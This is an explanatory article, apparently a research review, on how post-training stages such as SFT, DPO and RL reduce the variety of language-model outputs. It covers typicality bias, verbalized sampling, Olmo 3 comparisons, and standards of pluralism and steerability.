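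Their solution is to divide each reward by how often the answer appears in the current batch, which cancels the advantage of common answers. They tested it on a grid with four equally good regions. Standard GRPO ended up mostly in one region, while the corrected version covered all four, and its distance from the target distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

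The target distribution in these tests gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward. If every real baby name earned the same reward, a model that matched this target would suggest obscure names as often as popular ones. Its suggestions would be over-dispersed compared with people's.

### Typicality bias

A different explanation starts with the people whose preferences train the reward model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They point to psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. They model the reward as

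*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + *α* · ln *π*_ref(*y*) + noise,

where *r*_true is how good the answer really is and *π*_ref, the probability that a base model gives the text, stands in for how typical it is. A positive *α* means that people prefer the more typical of two equally good answers.

To test this, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The response to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of *α* was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

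Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

*π*\*(*y*) ∝ *π*_ref(*y*)^*γ* · exp(*r*_true(*y*)/*β*), where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*.

Equally good answers no longer keep their original probability ratio. If *α* equals *β*, then *γ* is 2 and a ratio of 10:1 becomes 100:1. The bias has the same effect on these answers as lowering the temperature, favouring those that were already most likely under the base model.

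The measured *α* shouldn't be used directly in this formula, because the test used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If a bias of 0.57 applies to the per-token average, its effect shrinks as responses get longer. With *β* = 0.05 and rewards on the same scale as in the test, a 10:1 ratio would become about 37:1 for two 20-token jokes but only about 11:1 for two 200-token answers.

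The test also can't show that people prefer typical text for its own sake. One of two equally correct responses may be clearer, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. The test doesn't measure how much of the collapse in real models comes from this bias, which would require training a model on preferences with the bias removed. And typicality bias can't explain collapse when a program assigns the rewards, as in the task of producing 1 or 2.

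### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* tests a remedy of the same name that requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to a request, and the most typical list of five jokes contains five different jokes. The paper compares this method with asking for one output at a time and with asking for five outputs without probabilities. The table shows an embedding-based diversity score, averaged over several models, and people's ratings of how different pairs of outputs were.

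| Task and measure | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity score (%) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, human rating (1–4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, diversity score (%) | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, human rating (1–4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, diversity score (%) | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, human rating (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

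For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well made more difference for poems and stories, at least according to the human raters. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it had little benefit on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers, its coverage was 92.8% without probabilities and 87.2% with them. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

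Training had not erased the alternatives, since the same model could still produce them when the remedy was used. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the remedy recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. But the output distribution for the original prompt stays as narrow as before, so someone who just asks for a joke about coffee will still get the usual one.

### Training can also bring variety closer to the target

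Skobelev and colleagues argue that mode collapse is not inherent in language models. They study supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples drawn from the target distribution. If someone repeated the training many times with fresh examples, the average collision ratio would satisfy

E[*R*] − 1 = (variance + squared bias + 2 Σ *pᵢbᵢ*) / *C*(*p*).

Here *pᵢ* is the target probability of answer *i*, *bᵢ* is the difference between the model's average probability for that answer and *pᵢ*, and *C*(*p*) is the target's collision probability. The variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ from one training run to the next, and the squared bias is Σ *bᵢ*².

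Variance always pushes a model towards collapse. Suppose a model learns a fair coin by copying the proportions in ten flips. Ten flips usually split unevenly, and any uneven split is more repetitive than a fair coin. *R* therefore averages 1.1, even though the model's probability of heads is correct on average. With 1,000 flips, *R* averages 1.001.

The last term can instead lower the model's collision probability. Suppose people give one answer 80% of the time and four others 5% each, so that *C*(*p*) is 0.65, and an untrained model gives all five equally often. The squared bias is 0.45, but the last term is −0.90, because the model gives too little probability to the answer that people favour. The model's collision probability is therefore 0.65 + 0.45 − 0.90 = 0.20, and *R* is 0.31. This means SFT does not inherently favour either collapse or over-dispersion. In experiments with thousands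 of very small models, Skobelev and colleagues found over-dispersion when models started from random settings and saw the least data, and collapse in most other cases.

Under their bound, the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. This limits *R* more tightly when the target's collision probability is high. If the divergence is 0.01, the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1, which keeps *R* below 1.2 for a fair coin but allows an *R* of up to 101 for the 1,000 baby names, whose collision probability is only 0.001. The divergence also adds up over the tokens of a long text, and once it reaches 1 the bound rules nothing out.

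To test the idea on human data, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a person's age, sex, education and other characteristics, and the model had to choose one of the listed answers. The target was how people in that group had answered. In another experiment, they compared the structure of programs using CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming problems. The table gives the median *R* for each model before fine-tuning, and for CodeNet also afterwards.

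| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | Election Studies | CodeNet, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 1.04 → 0.97 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.64 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.74 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 0.84 → 1.00 |

After fine-tuning on all the survey data, every median was between 0.99 and 1.02, and about 3,000 examples were enough to bring them all within 10% of 1. The models learned which answers people give as well as how varied those answers are. To match a group exactly, a typical model would have had to move 32% to 76% of its probability to other answers before fine-tuning, and 6% to 11% afterwards.

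Fine-tuning on a little data could make a model's variety worse. Qwen3.5-2B started with almost exactly the right variety on the General Social Survey, but its *R* rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before coming back down.

The CodeNet results are weaker evidence, especially for over-dispersion. The comparison includes only programs that Python can parse, which before fine-tuning made up 43% of Qwen3.5-2B's output and 14% of Qwen3.5-4B's. The models also ran with different default settings, so the differences between them may not reflect how varied their programs are.

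These results concern SFT on examples from the target, and preference training is a different problem. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the gap after preference training has two parts. One comes from limited data and imperfect optimisation, and may shrink with more data. The other is the difference between the target and the distribution that the objective favours, which more data doesn't remove. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of GX-Chen and colleagues. All four models had also been through instruction training before the experiments, so it is unclear which kind of training caused the high starting values.

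RL can also train a model to match a distribution, if the reward depends on how often the model gives each answer. *MaD-RL* (2026) builds such rewards by counting the model's answers during training and comparing their frequencies with a known target. The method suits a coin toss, where the right frequencies are known in advance, but for baby names someone would first have to choose the target.

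## How much variety language models lose in post-training

Researchers compare versions of a model saved at different stages of post-training to find out which stage reduces variety. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an influential early comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries (SFT), then trained it with RLHF on about 64,000 choices between two summaries. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version at temperature 1.

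The RLHF version's summaries of a given post were much less varied in wording and meaning, though they contradicted one another about as often. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of open models, in five sizes. In the largest, RLHF lowered the score for variety of wording (EAD) from 0.79 to 0.07 and the score for variety of meaning (mean embedding distance) from 0.45 to 0.06. But when they pooled one summary from each of many posts, both versions of this model scored 0.87 for wording and 0.73 for meaning. The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary each time for a given post, while still writing different summaries for different posts.

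Kirk and colleagues varied the penalty for moving away from the SFT model from 0.01 to 1 on LLaMA. As the penalty rose, variety within a prompt fell, although a stronger penalty should have preserved more variety according to the formula for the optimum. The summaries generally got worse too. Kirk and colleagues don't explain why.

They also compared SFT and RLHF models trained to follow general instructions and saw no meaningful difference in variety. They thought their measures might be at fault, because the measures suit short texts and these answers were long, with the RLHF model's longer still. They did not measure the base model in either task, so we can't tell from their results how much variety SFT had already removed.

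Later studies attributed the loss of variety to different stages of post-training. Karouzos and colleagues cite one that found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing, another that attributed the loss to the reward-based stage in creative tasks, and a third that attributed it to SFT in reasoning. They argue that these studies did not separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

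### Three ways of training Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, an open family whose developers released the training data and the models from every stage. They tested 13 versions with seven billion parameters each. One was the base model, and the rest came from three lines of training:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before answering. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RL followed.
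- **Instruct** models answer directly. The developers started from the Think model after SFT and gave it a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from more sources, without the reasoning. DPO and RL followed here too.
- **RL-Zero** models skip SFT and DPO. The developers applied RL directly to the base model, with six variants for different kinds of reward.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, maths, factual questions, general instructions, stories and conversations about contested values. For most tasks, Karouzos and colleagues used 500 prompts and drew 16 answers to each at temperature 0.6. They removed the Think models' reasoning and measured only the final answers.

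The table shows how the mean embedding distance changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Share of base variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi Score measures the effective number of different outputs in a sample. For samples of 16 outputs, it fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. For stories, it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it fell from 2.1 to 1.3 in Think and 1.5 in Instruct.

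The Instruct figure for SFT combines two rounds of training. The first round, shared with Think, cut variety to 38% of the base model's. Instruct's own second round then raised the average to 62%, probably because its examples came from more sources, though variety fell further on two of the 15 tasks.

DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think having little variety left to lose. If DPO removes a fixed share of what remains, that can't be the full explanation, because it removed 37% of Instruct's remaining variety but only about 11% of Think's. They suggest that once a model has collapsed, the preferred and rejected answers in each DPO pair are both close to what it already says, so training barely changes it. The two model lines also used different DPO data.

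RL had small average effects in both, but on GSM8K it lowered Instruct by 37 points, after DPO had raised it by 21. GSM8K accounts for about half of Instruct's average loss from RL.

RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence that RL preserves variety than it looks, because most of the RL-Zero models had not improved much. They solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

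After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model did improve its success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from under 2% to 67%. The embedding distance among all its programs rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44, but among correct programs it fell from 0.12 to 0.07. A measure of program structure barely changed, from 0.59 to 0.58. The base model produced so few correct programs that it is hard to say whether RL narrowed this model's solutions.

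### More varied words, less varied content

Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training often made outputs more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. For stories, EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the embedding distance, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Another likely reason is that the base model repeats itself within a single answer. EAD pools the words from all 16 outputs, so a text that keeps repeating a sentence lowers the score even if no other text contains that sentence. Base models are prone to such repetition at low temperatures. Raising the base model's temperature from 0.6 to 1 (with a slightly different cutoff for unlikely words) increased EAD for stories from 0.23 to 0.36, but the embedding distance only from 0.54 to 0.59. Some of the rise in EAD after post-training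 may therefore reflect less repetition within each story rather than more variety between stories.

Averaged over all 15 tasks, EAD rose from 0.43 to 0.58 in both finished models, but it fell on five tasks: one in news summarisation, two in maths and two in programming. On those five, the answers became more alike in both wording and meaning.

Contradictions followed a third pattern. In conversations about contested values, Think's embedding distance was 78% lower than the base model's, but its score for contradiction between answers was 1.04, only slightly below the base model's 1.09 and still above the neutral value of 1. Instruct's score fell to 0.95. Think's answers may still have reflected several points of view, or they may just have been inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell which.

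### Turning off the reasoning

Reasoning before answering might make a model's answers less varied if the reasoning always reaches the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each Think response with an empty reasoning section, so the model went straight to its answer. They report that variety did not recover on any task at any stage, and conclude that the collapse comes from what the model learned, not from the format of its responses.

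Their own figures support this for 12 of the 15 tasks. Across those, the finished Think model's average embedding distance was 0.118 with reasoning and 0.118 without it. But on the three summarisation tasks, variety roughly doubled:

| Summaries of | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
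| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The summaries also got worse without reasoning. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from bad summaries, since a summary can be bad in many different ways. The model also had no training in answering without reasoning, so the test puts it in an unfamiliar situation.

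Turning off reasoning also reduced accuracy on harder problems. On HumanEval, the success rate fell from 88% to 56%, even though the programs became more alike.

### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

A model that stops making mistakes loses some variety, because wrong answers often differ from one another. To separate this loss from a narrowing of correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured the embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt and among only the correct ones, for prompts with at least two correct answers. If the distance among correct answers falls by as much as the distance among all answers, removing errors can't explain the loss.

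They attribute 83% of the loss on IFEval, where the model has to obey checkable instructions such as format rules, to narrowing among correct answers. For MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, they give 38%. Their table implies higher shares for the finished models. On MBPP, the distance among all answers fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in Think, a drop of 0.202. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.196 to 0.064, a drop of 0.132, which is 65% of the first drop. The same calculation gives 62% for Instruct, which leaves 38% for removed errors, so they may have swapped the two shares in the text. For IFEval, it gives 95% for Think and 91% for Instruct.

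On HumanEval, at the other extreme, only about a tenth of the lost variety was among correct programs. The base model rarely solved these problems, so most of its variety was among incorrect programs.

These shares are rough because the two measurements cover different sets of problems. The base model gets two correct answers mainly on the easier problems, while the finished models do so on harder ones too. The comparison understates the narrowing if harder problems allow more kinds of solution, and overstates it if they allow fewer. Whether either kind of loss matters depends on what the user wants from the model.

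### How far the Olmo results reach

The study covers one model family at one size, with one training run for each version. It also uses one temperature, 0.6, although the developers recommend 1 for the base model. At the recommended settings, the base model's average embedding distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32. That difference is too small to explain a 62% loss, but the finished models' loss might be smaller or larger at other temperatures.

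The comparison between Think and Instruct can't isolate the effect of the training data, because Instruct's SFT began with a model that had already collapsed, while Think's began with the base model. The data also differed in several ways, including the number of sources, the presence of reasoning and the mix of tasks. Karouzos and colleagues therefore say only that the location of the collapse "co-varies" with the data. Their advice to use more teacher models is plausible, but they did not test it by changing only the number of teachers.

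### Random numbers and hiding places

In some tasks the right amount of variety is known. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They compared the base model with Llama-Instruct, Meta's own post-trained version, and with three models trained with an open recipe called Tülu 3, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe, which adds RL. Each model gave 1,500 valid answers.

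All the post-trained models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base model also chose 7 more than any other number, but its answers were much closer to even. On a standard measure, the post-trained models were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem in the smaller, eight-billion-parameter models. When their next-token predictions had at least as much entropy as the base model's, their numbers were still less evenly spread, because much of the extra randomness went into invalid answers.

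West and Potts also had the models play two games against a program that had access to their probabilities and chose the best reply to the most likely move. A perfectly random player would break even in rock-paper-scissors and win about 86% of rounds in this version of hide-and-seek, where the model picks a hiding place. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for models with 70 billion parameters.

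| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In both games, the SFT model was the closest to the base model. But in hide-and-seek, SFT still lowered the score the most, by 45 points compared with 36 for DPO. In rock-paper-scissors, DPO lowered it more than SFT did. RL made little difference in either game. The smaller models showed the same pattern for SFT and DPO, but RL lowered their scores by about five points in each game.

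West and Potts also held small poetry contests on four topics, with five poems from each of three models. Human raters always chose a poem by the base model as the most original, but never as the most pleasant. That fits the other results, although originality isn't the same as variety.

### Comparing finished models with people

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured how many useful alternatives a user would get by asking a finished model the same thing ten times. Two answers counted as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names didn't count as different. A classifier made these decisions and agreed with human labels 79% of the time. The 1,100 prompts included real questions to ChatGPT and requests such as naming a capital city in Africa.

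At temperature 1, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers in ten tries, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers varied more than those of most of the models. The researchers point out that answers from a group of colleagues probably vary less than people's answers in general.

Smaller models tended to give more varied answers. Google's Gemma 2 gave 5.7 different answers with two billion parameters, 3.3 with nine billion and 3.0 with 27 billion. Some of that variety was of little use. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters gave the most different answers of all 20 models, 6.7, but scored below GPT-4o on a measure that also includes quality. Given this trend, results from a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model may not apply to much larger ones.

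All 20 models had been through post-training, so these results can't show which stage reduced their variety or how varied the base models were. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

### More tries at a problem

Researchers who study reasoning often use pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any try, while another always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. On average, the first model solves 5 problems with one try at each, 56 with 16 tries, and 96 with 64. The second solves 60 however many tries it gets. So training can make a model more reliable and still reduce the number of problems it can ever solve.

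Karouzos and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found this pattern at different stages of post-training. Dang and colleagues found that SFT on reasoning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@*k*. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook models trained by RL on checkable answers once each had enough tries.

The Olmo models showed the same tendency, but the base model usually still solved fewer problems than the post-trained models when each had 16 tries. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one try and with 16.

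| Benchmark | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH algebra problems | 50 → 76 | 77 → 79 | 71 → 81 |
| MBPP | 24 → 54 | 44 → 58 | 38 → 53 |
| TruthfulQA | 10 → 29 | 9 → 19 | 8 → 20 |

The base model clearly overtook both finished models only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people tend to answer with common misconceptions. Sixteen tries are too few to test Yue and colleagues' finding, which concerns many more tries.

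A model that always gives the same correct answer scores 100% on pass@*k*, so pass@*k* doesn't measure variety directly. Majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, gives another indication of how much variety helps. Think without reasoning and an RL-Zero model each solved about 49% of the algebra problems with one try. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting over 16 answers improved its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

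### Why studies blame different stages

Part of the disagreement comes from where each study starts measuring. Kirk and colleagues started after SFT, so they could find a loss only at the RLHF stage, while studies that apply RL directly to a base model can find one only at the RL stage. The kind of RL also differs. Kirk and colleagues used RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, whereas Olmo 3's RL used checkable rewards and no such penalty.

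The SFT data could explain more of the difference in how much variety RLHF removes. Examples from a narrow source should produce narrow outputs, leaving little variety for later stages to remove. Kirk and colleagues' results on two tasks fit this idea. Their summarisation model learned from summaries by many Reddit users, and RLHF then removed most of its variety. Their instruction-following model learned from the answers of a single OpenAI model, and RLHF made no meaningful difference to its variety. Kirk and colleagues suggest that their measures worked poorly on long answers, which is also plausible, and both explanations could be true. A direct test would train copies of one base model on equally large sets of examples that differ only in how many sources they come from.

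## When narrowing is a loss and when it is quality control

The argument that alignment fine-tuning does harm by narrowing a model's outputs needs three premises:

- Outputs become less varied.
- Some of what disappears was worth having.
- Users can't get it back by asking.

Studies of models before and after post-training mostly find that outputs become less varied, at least across repeated answers to the same prompt. But if the missing answers were all wrong or useless, the narrowing is just quality control. And if users can still get the missing answers by asking, fine-tuning has only changed the model's default response to prompts that don't ask for anything more specific. That can be a nuisance, but it is a much smaller harm than losing those answers altogether.

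### Counting only useful outputs

Strings of random words are extremely varied and no use to anyone. Shypula and colleagues therefore measure effective semantic diversity, which counts only outputs that pass a quality test and differ in meaning. For *K* outputs to one prompt,

effective semantic diversity = (number of different meanings among the valid outputs) / *K*.

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 run, each doing something different. Its score is 8/32 = 0.25. After fine-tuning, 24 of the 32 programs run, but they do only 12 different things. The score rises to 12/32 = 0.375, even though the working programs have become more repetitive.

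Shypula and colleagues wrote 108 programming tasks that describe a function's inputs and let the model decide what the function does. They drew 32 programs per task and counted a program as valid if it returned a result for every test input without an error. They treated programs with matching results as the same. For example, a function that sums a list of numbers differs from one that returns the largest.

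The models come from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families and include versions trained with the open Tülu recipes. The table compares preference-tuned models (trained with DPO or RL) with SFT models. Each figure is an effect size, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

| Compared with SFT | Share of valid programs | Effective semantic diversity | Variety among valid programs only |
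|---|---|---|---|
| RL models | +3.19 | +2.49 | −3.12 |
| DPO and RL models together | +0.97 | +0.77 | −1.31 |

Preference-tuned models produced more repeats among their valid programs, but they wrote so many more valid programs that the number of different ones rose. Most of this gain came from RL, though the RL result comes from only three models. DPO models scored slightly higher than SFT models (0.39), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In Olmo 3, too, some of the lost variety was errors and some came from correct answers becoming more alike.

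Validity is a weak test here, since a function that returns its first input unchanged would pass. The result shows that RL models wrote more kinds of programs that run, but the additional kinds may not be useful.

The comparison also depends on taking 32 samples. Suppose 5% of a base model's programs are valid, spread evenly over 1,000 behaviours, while 90% of a fine-tuned model's are valid, spread evenly over 20. With 32 samples, the base model's valid programs cover about 1.6 behaviours on average, and the fine-tuned model's cover about 15. With 1,000 samples, the base model's cover about 49, while the fine-tuned model's can't cover more than 20. Someone who can easily generate many programs and discard the broken ones might therefore prefer the base model.

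### Better stories that are more alike

Shypula and colleagues also had the models write stories for 100 creative writing prompts. No program can test whether two stories mean the same thing, so GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, rated each story's quality and how much pairs of stories overlapped in concept and theme. The score for a pair is

*V*(*g*) · *V*(*g′*) · (1 − *Sim*(*g*, *g′*)),

where *V* is quality and *Sim* is similarity, both between 0 and 1. The table gives averages over three prompt formats for models built on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, multiplied by 100.

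| Model | Quality | Difference between stories | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| Tülu after SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| Tülu after DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |

SFT doubled the useful variety. After that, quality kept rising but the stories grew more alike, so useful variety stayed roughly the same. Shypula and colleagues report that preference-tuned models gain substantially over SFT models in creative writing (effect size 1.54), but neither these scores nor the 70-billion-parameter Tülu models show such a gain.

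The formula determines how much extra quality makes up for lost variety. It multiplies by quality twice, once for each story. If it multiplied by the average quality only once, the SFT model would score about 33 and the full-recipe model about 25. Which version is right depends on how the stories will be used. Someone who will read only one story should care mostly about quality, while an editor collecting ideas for an anthology might accept some bad stories in exchange for more plots.

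### Several viewpoints in one answer

Counting whole outputs can also miss variety that has moved inside each output. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the base and chat versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, an open model from 2023. They used 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as who is the greatest woman in history. They drew five answers to each question and measured how much the answers' words overlapped.

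On the controversial questions, the average overlap rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model. But GPT-4 labelled each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other", and by those labels most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model's tended to present both. The chat model's answers were also far longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37. Some of the extra overlap may come from length alone, since two long answers to the same question have more chances to share words.

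To see what the chat answers had left out, Lake and colleagues then had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content appeared in a chat answer to the same question. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer were mostly unhelpful, and some weren't answers at all. They conclude that quality control and combining several answers into one largely explain the apparent loss of diversity.

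This is good evidence that not every drop in variety removes something valuable, but it covers only two sets of English questions and small models. GPT-4 may also have marked down useful answers because they were unusual. Lake and colleagues warn against concluding that language models will handle diverse viewpoints well when the stakes are high.

Lake and colleagues also got the base model to imitate the chat model without any training, by showing it three sample questions and answers. Helpfulness on the controversial questions rose from 2.2 to 4.0 out of 5, while word overlap rose only from 0.17 to 0.23. This suggests that much of the improvement is possible with little loss of variety. It doesn't show that all of it is, because the chat model was more helpful still, at 4.8.

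### Three standards for representing disagreement

Lake and colleagues took their terms from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, who distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic, or able to represent people's differing values and views:

- **Distributional pluralism** means that the model gives each answer as often as some population does.
- **Overton pluralism** means that the model presents every reasonable answer, which it can do within one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
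- **Steerable pluralism** means that the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone specifies it.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, compare three kinds of pluralistic model using an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In the example, 50% of people favour a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change. A distributionally pluralistic model gives these answers in the same proportions. An Overton-pluralistic model describes all three positions every time. A steerable model, told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, answers on that basis.

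Without further instructions, a single model can't meet both the distributional and the Overton standard on this question. If we count answers as the same when they cover the same positions, the distributional model has an effective number of about 2.6 distinct answers and the Overton model has 1. The Overton model would therefore look collapsed on a measure of variety across outputs, even though each of its answers covers all the positions that the distributional model spreads across many answers.

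Distributional pluralism suits simulations of a population, such as trying out a survey before running it. It is a poor standard for customer support, where a company wants predictable answers, and a model that met it would repeat harmful opinions as often as people express them. Someone also has to choose which population the model should match. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a narrow distribution is correct when people agree. They also show that matching a population overall can hide errors about the groups within it. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size support a policy, a model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% right.

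By this standard, narrowing was a loss in older models. Sorensen and colleagues compared the distributions of models' and people's answers to international opinion surveys, using a distance that is 0 when the two are identical. For US answers, the distance rose from 0.37 in the base version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 0.53 in the aligned version. It rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for OpenAI's GPT-3.

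**Overton pluralism** suits advice on questions without an agreed answer. The danger is false balance, giving a fringe view the same weight as a well-supported one. Wu and Bodhwani therefore measure both coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of people's positions that the model includes, and validity is the share of the model's positions that people support. If people hold four positions and a model lists five, three of which match, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Listing more positions can raise coverage, but unsupported ones lower validity.

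**Steerable pluralism** suits tools that people want to adapt to their own values. A model told to answer as a member of some group may change its answers but just produce a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether the instruction moves the model's answers closer to those the group actually gives. Developers also have to decide which perspectives a model should refuse to adopt.

### Training a model to take one side

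Steerability is the most important standard for judging whether users can get missing answers by asking. Asking a model for several answers at once recovers much of its lost variety, but doesn't test whether the model can take a view that training has discouraged. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this by training models to favour one side of cultural-value questions.

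Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify one. Steerability loss means that instructions to take a different perspective become less effective. A model can show default collapse without steerability loss. For example, it might suggest recipes with meat by default but switch to vegan ones when the user mentions being vegan.

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions. Each offers two actions from opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, which made twelve copies. Each copy saw about 220 to 250 questions, three times over. They then ran three tests on questions the copies hadn't seen:

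- **Default:** the model picks an action without any instruction about values.
- **Steering:** the prompt tells the model to follow one side's values, and then, separately, the other's. A question counts only if the model obeys both times.
- **Recognition:** the prompt describes one side's values and asks which action expresses them. A question counts only if the model is right about both sides.

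The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1. Its last column shows the effect of a repair in which Dierking and colleagues trained the collapsed models further, only on recognition questions.

| Test | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

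The results were almost the same for questions about work and family, two topics that Dierking and colleagues had left out of training. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini had similar effects, and a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model made them larger. Steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty and fell below 25% with the weakest.

RLHF also turned modest majorities into much larger ones. With the weakest penalty, when 75% of the preference labels favoured one side, Llama 3.1 chose that side by default on 93% of questions, about the same as when all the labels favoured it. When 55% of the labels favoured one side, it chose that side on 70% of questions. These results are less reliable than those for SFT because the test compares only the probabilities of the two answer letters, and the RLHF models often put most of their probability on other words.

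### Can't or won't?

Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to find out why steering failed. They classed a failure as "won't" if the model recognised the requested side but didn't choose it, and as "can't" if it didn't recognise that side. Most questions where steering failed also failed the recognition test, so they attribute most of the loss to "can't".

The test may not separate the two cleanly. A model that guessed at random would get both sides right about 25% of the time, but the trained models did so only 11% of the time. That could happen if they had learned to pick the favoured action in any multiple-choice question of this kind, regardless of its content. That habit would cause failures on both tests even if the models could still tell the two sides apart.

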